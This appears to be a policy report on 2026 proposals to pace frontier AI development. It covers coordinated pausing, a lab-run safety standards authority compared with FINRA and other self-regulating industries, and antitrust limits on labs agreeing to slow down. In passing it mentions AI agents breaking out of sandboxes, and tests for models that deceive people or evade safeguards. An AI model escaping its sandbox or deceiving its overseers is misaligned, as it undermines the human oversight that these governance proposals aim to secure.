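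| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland expects the six-week delay in pretraining to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably start the postponed run with better methods. All these figures depend on a model of how AI will automate research, and Lifland is very uncertain about them. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated delays themselves.

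Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer far too small and wants the industry to stop. He compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. If six more generations of models separate Anthropic from dangerous AI, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits add up to 84 days.

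Lifland also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious about a deal. He thinks making the most powerful systems safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the public would lose the technology's benefits. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, a lead over China might provide most of that time, but if the work takes ten years, the US would need China's cooperation.

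### Would a slowdown protect the leader?

Karpf grants that Amodei means what he says but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he said it. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his essay, Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would not require labs to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

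Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. For example, a leading lab might score 100 on some index and a follower 90, with both improving by 20 points a year. The follower would match the leader's present score in six months, or in a year if an agreement halved both labs' rate of progress. The gap would still be 10 points, but the leader could sell its current model for twice as long before the follower matched it.

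A ceiling has the opposite effect. If no lab may go above 110 until it passes certain safety tests, the leader reaches 110 in six months and has to wait. The follower arrives six months later, and the leader loses its advantage unless it has passed the tests by then. Anthropic's 14-day wait could also favour followers if every lab adopted its wording, because it covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab that was only catching up could use its new model for research immediately.

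Amodei's proposal for "limits on the rate" of progress sounds more like the first arrangement than the second. But Anthropic would also lose something by slowing down, because if AI is speeding up AI research, the lab with the best model has the most to gain from an unrestricted race. Altman, Musk and Hassabis might have feared falling further behind, which would explain their support even if they weren't concerned about safety.

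Unlike the September proposal, the two November measures bind only Anthropic. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's by then, so a delay carried some risk of losing the lead. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Häggström's and Lifland's view that the sacrifice was small.

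### Pausing when a test fails

Pacing as Amodei describes it has no trigger and no end date. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a more specific arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which labs work at their own speed until a test finds something dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
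3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to do so. They could share one auditor and all pause if any of their models failed, or the law could require them to test and pause.

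OpenAI took the second step when it paused after the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody took the third. Although Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, no agreement required Anthropic or Google to stop similar work, so they could use OpenAI's pause to move ahead. Nobody took the last step either, because OpenAI relied on its own confidence in its safeguards.

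The main advantage of a trigger is that labs lose time only when there is evidence of danger. It also gives the pause a stated purpose and an end, which makes the pause harder to use as cover for competing less. But a lab that tests carelessly will find fewer reasons to stop, and a lab that has fallen behind gains if its own failed test halts the leaders. A shared auditor would help with both problems, because labs would no longer evaluate themselves or decide which results to report.

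A trigger suits Amodei's second reason for slowing down better than his first. A test can catch an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, but rapid self-improvement may produce no single failure, only a series of acceptable models that arrive too fast for anyone to understand them. Lifland thinks people will inevitably argue about whether a particular model is too dangerous while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing power more easily than danger, but a cap would also slow harmless research.

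### Promises that depend on a rival

A lab can also promise to slow down if its competitors do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading AI company that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar.

But two labs can make such a promise and still carry on at full speed, each waiting for the other. A common starting date would solve this if each lab could see whether the other had kept to it. One lab could also go first, as Anthropic did in admitting evaluators, and OpenAI followed within hours. But slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice than admitting a few evaluators, so neither lab may want to go first.

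The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think the labs are closer to agreement than they appear. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only for fear that another will leave first. If the comparison holds, the labs mainly need assurance that the others will cooperate, and punishment is less necessary.

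This is like the version of the two-lab game in which a lab does best by copying its rival. Landemore and Tang are right if racing alone brings only a small or temporary advantage. But if a lab could use a short lead to automate its research and stay ahead for good, it might gain more by racing alone than by slowing down with its rival, and assurance that the rival would slow down too would not be enough. Amodei's own account of recursive self-improvement makes that possibility more likely.

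They also argue that the labs cannot provide the assurance themselves. Evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. It would have a better claim than three chief executives to decide how much risk the public should accept. But it would still need inspectors to report on the labs, and a government as hostile to a slowdown as Trump's could ignore its decision.

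### Four models in three weeks

The labs' releases after September look nothing like a slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | Google |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

The models were also better than their predecessors. Carbon scored nine points higher than Google's previous model on Artificial Analysis' index. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. That gain would have taken about four months at the old rate. A week later, Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level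 with Fable 5.2.

These results are evidence that the September replies did not slow the industry at once. They are weaker evidence about whether the labs have since changed course, because a release reflects decisions made months earlier. Fable 5.2 appeared 58 days after Amodei's essay. If Anthropic kept to about the same schedule as for Fable 5.1, most of the new model's pretraining was finished before he published.

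Anthropic chose to release the finished model when it could have held it back. Delaying the launch would not necessarily have slowed its research, since staff can use an unreleased model. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included, and that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump. A lab could stop launching products while it kept developing models quickly in private, or keep launching models it had already trained while it slowed work on the next ones.

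METR studied Anthropic from the inside, but its study ended on 29 October and measured progress over the previous year, so it cannot show whether the company slowed down after September either. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run to January, and any effect on its releases probably won't appear before the spring of 2027. Repeating METR's study around then, including the dropped check on computing power, would test Amodei's promise better than counting launches.

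## Could a standards body run by the labs be fair to those outside it?

A standards body run by the labs could treat outsiders fairly only if the labs could not outvote everyone else and companies could appeal its decisions to someone independent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch such a body by early 2027. Press reports describe its planned functions in some detail, but not who would vote on its rules or who could overturn its decisions.

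### From a supervised body to a private one

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US body that would test the most capable models before release. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would pay most of the cost. Its board would include independent technical experts and "open-source representatives". Any model that scored high enough on benchmarks the body chose would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not anyone could download it.

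At first, labs would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

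The proposal won support from people who seldom agree about AI policy. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing and an American-led system that could limit access to dangerous models.

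The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would have put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

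The labs were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and do not appear to have launched it by early December.

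The labs first asked for a supervised body, which weakens the accusation that they chose a private one to escape the government. But a private body could still favour its founders, whatever they originally wanted.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises. This last task could be valuable, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own limits and appointed nobody to judge whether it had respected them.

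The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members think it lacks the resources to keep up. In July it also lost its director, who had been in the job for about three months. If the authority only accredits testers, an outsider who distrusts one tester can hire another, but if it both writes the standards and runs the tests, a developer it treats unfairly has no other tester to turn to.

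The candidates for the authority's leading posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, are possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know as much about testing models as almost anyone, but METR might want accreditation from the authority that Barnes would advise, and Christiano would be advising on rules for OpenAI. The field has so few experts that the authority can hardly avoid all such conflicts, so it needs a rule about when an adviser must stay out of a decision.

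Like the authority, the six signatories of the White House Accord plan to work out common standards. The accord, which Duball describes as a decision to stick with self-regulation, came five days after The Information's report. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the public version of the standards body. All six are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, probably before the authority can accredit any. If the authority later refuses to accredit an auditor that Google or OpenAI already uses, outsiders will have some evidence of its independence.

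### The fear of an entry barrier

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, made his "cartel" accusation on 13 September in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Californian companies writing them for the world while also deciding how fast the technology moves. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports the same complaint. Stan notes that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation that month. 李 reports a worry inside the industry that open-weight developers would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

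Gomez supports his case with two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, so it recognised three rating firms without publishing criteria for recognising others. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez writes that only three firms were still recognised 25 years later, and that they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

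The SEC recognised four more credit rating agencies between 1982 and 1992, but mergers reduced the number to three again. In 2006 Congress required the SEC to register qualified applicants under published rules and decide each application by a deadline. More agencies have since registered, yet the original three still issue more than nine in ten ratings. Opening the market after 30 years did little to change who led it, which is a good reason to publish the criteria for AI auditors before the authority accredits the first one.

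His other example is an exemption from competition law that Europe gave carmakers in 1985. Carmakers had argued that they should control who could sell and repair their cars because modern cars were so complex and so important to safety. The European Commission tightened the exemption in 2002, partly to help independent repairers. Large labs can make much the same argument about AI.

The main reply to Gomez is that the authority would leave most companies alone. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Cohere's models are not among the most capable, so the company would probably not have to pay or wait for an assessment. 李 reports that even Meta and many open-weight developers are unlikely to face assessment in the first round, although they could if their models became capable enough.

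The exemption answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about who writes the rules. A company that is exempt from the tests may also be absent when the authority designs them. If Meta's next model crosses the threshold in 2027, Meta could face tests that its three closest competitors wrote with their own models in mind. An exemption could even hurt a company if customers misunderstand it. A hospital choosing between a model the authority has certified and one the authority never examined may well choose the first, although the second is exempt only because it is less dangerous. Hassabis writes that being a designated frontier lab "would carry significant prestige", which a company outside the group would lack.

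The authority has not decided who can join, so Cohere and Meta might still take part in the drafting. The membership decision will matter more to them than the exemption.

### How FINRA works, and what the labs would leave out

The labs took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry pays for it and partly runs it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members. It inspects brokers and can fine or expel them. A firm that trades shares for the public generally has to belong, so expulsion usually ends its business.

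A great deal of law limits that power. Congress authorized such bodies in 1938 and had the SEC supervise them. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for public comment. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to a panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. The industry's seats include three for small firms, one for a medium-sized firm and three for large ones.

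| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Unspecified | None |
| Supervisor | The SEC | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | Undecided |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
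| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release, once compulsory | Not reported |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then the courts | Unspecified | Not reported |

Even with these controls, FINRA has many critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokers who pay for it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it used public records that were also available to FINRA.

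This kind of leniency hurts customers first. It may also hurt small competitors, because a fixed fine, like a fixed compliance cost, burdens the smallest firms most.

If membership were voluntary, the labs' standards body would be less dangerous to outsiders than FINRA, but also less useful to the public. A lab that disliked a test result could resign and release its model anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, therefore wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory standards, with independent audits. That move would sharply increase the risk to outsiders, because failing a test would then keep their products out of the country. Setting up a supervising agency before the tests become compulsory would be safer than adding one afterwards.

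A voluntary standard can also become compulsory without a decision by the authority. An insurer might refuse to cover uncertified models, or a government department might refuse to buy them. The outsider would then need the certificate to do business but have none of the protections the law gives a broker.

### Two industries that policed themselves

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. The institute's teams, which include staff from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant and rate it. The institute shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer uses the ratings to help set premiums, so companies pay more if their ratings are bad.

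Joseph Rees describes how this pressure works in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the closure, it told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees thinks the institute's influence depended partly on the commission's power to close a plant when persuasion failed.

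The industry's unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the institute does not deserve all the credit.

After Three Mile Island, each nuclear company knew that another company's accident could close its own plants, and the leading AI labs have a similar reason to worry about each other's mistakes. That similarity is encouraging, but most of the electricity companies could share their secrets with an inspector from another company because they hardly competed. They sold power in their own territories at prices that state officials set. The institute also had almost no newcomers to exclude, since American companies ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a lab-run body would be fair to a newcomer.

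The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers responded with the Responsible Care programme, which the main US trade association adopted in 1988. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years the association did not require outside audits or expel companies that ignored the codes.

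In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Some members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of spending money on cleaner plants. Their plants may also have been harder to clean up.

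In 2013, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%, a much better result than the one for emissions. The estimate depends on a statistical correction for the kinds of company that chose to join, but the difference makes sense because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the damage from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

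A lab-run authority might show the same pattern. The labs have their own reasons to prevent the theft of model weights or a repeat of the break-in at Hugging Face, but less reason to spend money preventing harms that affect strangers and that nobody can trace to a particular model.

### Two safety codes that companies turned on a rival

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a private body, but 46 US states had adopted its boiler safety code by the time a case about the code reached the Supreme Court. The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began to sell a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

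John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. His reply, on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a device with a delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to warn customers away from Hydrolevel.

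Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the same subcommittee, which James by then chaired. He did not vote on it, but he helped draft ASME's answer. Hydrolevel never recovered and sold its remaining assets. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although the society had gained nothing.

Hydrolevel was ruined without any change to the code's wording, and even a well-drafted AI standard could be abused in the same way. Suppose a hospital is about to buy an open-weight model, and an official of the authority who is on leave from a large lab writes that downloadable models "may not satisfy" its monitoring standard. The hospital's lawyers would probably stop the purchase at once, before anyone established what the standard required.

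The second case involved a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which writes a model electrical code that many US states and cities adopt. In 1980 the association had to decide whether to approve plastic tubing, which competed with steel tubing, for electrical wires. A panel of experts had approved the proposal, but it still needed a majority of the members at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest maker of steel tubing, and its allies spent more than $100,000 recruiting about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote, and few of them knew enough about the subject to speak. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

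A plastics company, Indian Head, appealed to the association's board and lost, because the steel companies had followed the rules on membership and voting. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat their conduct as protected political lobbying. The steel companies had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. That argument might have been right, but the vote could not show whether it was, because the steel companies had paid for a large share of their votes.

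### Designing against the abuse

Each abuse in these cases suggests a rule that would have made it harder. The table compares what is known of the labs' plan with these rules, and with some that address the cost problems in earlier examples.

| Design feature | Abuse it makes harder | What the labs have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced votes | Founders outvote or pack the body | Hassabis wanted some independent seats; no later details |
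| Published reasons | A private letter discredits a rival | No reported plan |
| Independent appeals | The author of a decision reviews it | No reported plan |
| Performance-based tests | A standard requires the founders' technology | Standards not yet written |
| Capability triggers | Harmless models bear the cost | Yes, with levels undecided |
| Shared testing tools | Insiders know the tests in advance | Hassabis wanted industry money for large-scale testing |
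| Paid-for audits for small firms | Fixed fees drive out newcomers | No reported plan |
| Expiry dates | A useless test survives because it excludes rivals | Hassabis wanted frequent updates to the tests |

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, normally lets no single interest hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Under that rule, the frontier labs could hold at most five seats on a board of 15. But the cap would fail if the board counted the labs' investors as a separate interest. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a seat for cloud providers could go to a company that profits when a frontier lab does.

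If the remaining seats went to Cohere, Mistral and Meta, these followers could also vote for rules that burden only the leaders, and they too might agree to compete less. A board with a majority from outside the industry would avoid both dangers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends bringing government and civil society into the process. FINRA already has such a majority, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Annual disclosure of every member's jobs, shares and consulting fees would at least make the drift visible.

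Hardin could answer his own question because nobody else at ASME had to see his reasoning. If the authority published each interpretation with its writers' names and employers, a competitor could object before customers relied on it. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for breaking into a hospital's computers. The authority could still publish its decision and the rule it applied, and show the details to the developer and to an appeal panel with security clearance.

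That panel should be able to consider whether a decision was right, since Indian Head lost its internal appeal because it showed only that the vote was unfair. The panel also needs a deadline, because an appeal that takes a year won't help a company with six months of cash. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal regulator, would subject emergency government action to prompt judicial review. A private authority could not arrange court review of its decisions so easily, but it could agree in advance to obey an independent arbitrator.

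### Testing what a model can do

A standard can require a result or a method. If the aim is to stop a model from helping a novice make a pathogen, a performance-based standard would limit how much the model could help novices in a controlled test. A standard that required a particular filter on the developer's servers would exclude every open-weight model, even one that had never learned the relevant biology.

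Hassabis's list mixes the two. Testing for deception measures performance, but he also wants models to mark the images they generate and to reason in words that people can read. Users of downloaded models can often switch off the marking, and a company might invent a safer model that does not reason in words. The authority could instead test whether an inspector can find out why a model acted as it did, and accept readable reasoning as one way to pass.

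The science behind performance tests is still immature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models quickly outgrow benchmarks, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate may be out of date the next day if the system changes. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find "significant ambiguity" about what international standards for advanced AI should cover, when to write them and who should do it. Where nobody can measure the result, a regulator may have to require a particular method temporarily. The regulator should then let developers propose other methods and publicly explain any refusal.

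The threshold that triggers testing is hard to set. Suppose the authority tests every model that scores at least 60 on its benchmarks, and the leader reaches 60 today. A developer 93 days behind, as Moonshot was in December, would face the test about three months later, and much smaller firms would follow within a few years. The authority could exempt them by raising the threshold as the leaders improved, but it would then leave some dangerous models untested, such as one that can shut down a hospital, because the leaders' models could do more damage.

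It would make more sense to tie the trigger for testing to a dangerous ability and not change it until defences improved. Small firms would then eventually face the tests, so the authority would have to pay for some or all of their assessments.

How members pay for the authority itself matters even more. Suppose the authority costs $100 million a year and has four members, three with revenue of $20 billion each and one with $40 million. Equal fees would cost each member $25 million, which is more than half of the small firm's revenue. Fees proportional to revenue would cost the small firm about $67,000.

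Large labs would then provide nearly all the money, which could give them influence. To limit that influence, Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while the labs pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons. This would give Cohere's testers the same tools as Google's. It would also weaken the labs' most effective threat, which is to withhold money, because a lab that did so would damage its own testing equipment and leave the rule unchanged.

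Shared tools create another problem, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass. Hassabis wants the authority to write secret tests eventually, but the first tests would come from consultations with the frontier labs. Those labs might therefore know questions that a newcomer would have to guess. The authority could release a practice version to everyone on the same day and keep the real questions secret from both its founders and outsiders.

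### When a rule should end

A company that benefits from a barrier will seldom ask a regulator to remove it. If tests have expiry dates, anyone who wants to keep one must show that it is still useful. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first and dropping those that no longer distinguish one model from another.

ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would end the whole federal scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is a long time in this industry; nine years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. The blueprint would also prevent standards from ever falling below a level already set. This would stop the labs from quietly weakening a rule, but it could also preserve an expensive test that turned out to protect nobody. A review could allow the authority to drop a test if the authority published evidence that the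 public would be no less safe.

If rules expire, however, a lab could escape a useful one by delaying its renewal, and a board that needs a large majority might never renew a controversial one. The safest arrangement might be for individual tests to expire quickly while the duty to undergo testing continues.

Several accredited bodies could also share the work, so that no single authority controlled entry to the market. Each would have a reason to serve small developers quickly. But developers could choose the most lenient body, as bond issuers could look for the rating firm that gave the best grade. A government would have to oversee these bodies, and the labs' present plan does not include one.

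*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two of them rely on independent verification organisations for testing. If one of the bills became law after the labs' authority had started work, the regulator might adopt the authority's standards to save time, as the states did with the boiler code. Cohere and Moonshot would then have to obey rules from a body in which they had no vote, so it would help them to have a vote and a right of appeal before the authority writes its first standard.

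## When does cooperation on safety break competition law?

In the United States, labs can lawfully cooperate on much of their safety work, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to release or improve their models more slowly. A sincere belief that the delay would save lives does not protect them. No court has yet ruled on such an agreement between AI companies, though four subscribers asked one to do so in a lawsuit they filed in September 2026.

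### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to hold back a model does not break it. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay raise no problem under section 1 if the company decided on them alone.

Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and some boycotts. In these cases, courts will not consider evidence that the prices were fair or the motives good.

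Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The companies can then answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

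For the worst agreements, the Justice Department can seek prison terms of up to ten years and fines of $100 million or more. Customers can sue for three times what they lost, and one participant in the agreement may have to pay the whole sum.

### Why danger is not a defence

The labs' best argument for slowing down together is that competition pushes each of them to take risks. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

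The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. The Court did not examine whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for an exception.

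The two-lab game is a numerical version of the engineers' argument, since competition leads both labs to rush. Anthropic could present much stronger evidence of danger than the engineers did, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. That might not help, because the Court objected to the kind of argument rather than the quality of the evidence.

Labs can still defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition. For example, a hospital that can't easily tell whether a model is safe may buy nothing. If several labs agree on a common test and publish the results, the hospital can compare their models and may buy one. In the Allied Tube case, about the packed vote on plastic tubing, the Supreme Court acknowledged that private safety standards can help competition if experts write them on the merits and the procedure keeps out bias.

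That defence works best when the safety measure benefits the model's own buyers. Common release rules are mainly meant to protect everyone else, and that protection is much harder to present as a benefit to competition under antitrust law.

Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement by MIT and the Ivy League universities not to outbid each other with financial aid. It told the trial judge to take seriously the claim that the agreement let more poor students attend. But the universities could say the agreement gave those students a wider choice of colleges, whereas a lab that delays a model gives customers less choice, at least for a while.

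### From threat sharing to an agreed delay

The four degrees of cooperation do not carry the same legal risk.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment in a US court | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and incidents | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Revealing prices, launch dates or the strength of unreleased models |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Forbidding members to do better than the standard |
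| A body that tests or certifies models | Rule of reason in most cases | Members agreeing not to supply or host uncertified models |
| An agreement to delay or slow down | Possibly condemned outright | Covering every model, with no stated danger and no end date |

A warning about a jailbreak leaves rival labs free to compete. It becomes riskier if it also reveals launch plans, as in "we found this in the model we plan to launch in March". The Frontier Model Forum's lawyers would have good reason to remove that statement.

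Standards and certificates usually survive legal challenges if outsiders can use them on fair terms. The legal risk is greatest when the cooperating firms control something that outsiders need. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that smaller AI firms use. If they agreed to host only models that a lab-run body had certified, a firm without the certificate could quickly lose its customers, and a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

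An agreement to delay releases limits what the labs sell, and courts have condemned agreements to limit output for more than a century. In an example from Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, several labs with similar new models agree to offer them only to trusted partners at first, so that attackers can't reach any of them. One lab restricting access alone would achieve little if its rivals released equally capable models to everyone. But the agreement could look like a limit on output, which is "potentially a *per se* violation".

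Courts condemn a type of agreement outright, under the per se rule, only when they have seen it often enough to know that it is nearly always harmful. They have seldom seen competitors agree to hold back a dangerous product, so they may not apply that rule. A judge might instead use the rule of reason for a two-week delay that lets three labs fix the same fault in their hospital software. A permanent limit on how fast all models may improve would be much harder to defend under either test.

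### Two groups of carmakers that held back cleaner technology

The closest precedents come from the car industry, and both began with engineers discussing a public problem.

In the early 1950s American carmakers agreed to work together on smog, which scientists had linked to exhaust fumes in Los Angeles. They later agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under the Sherman Act. It accused them of using this cooperation to avoid competing to develop and install pollution controls. According to the department, the companies had agreed that none of them would install a new device before a set date.

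The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which under state law made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Those devices showed that the 1967 date was not a technical limit, and the carmakers then found that they could have their own ready a year earlier than they had said.

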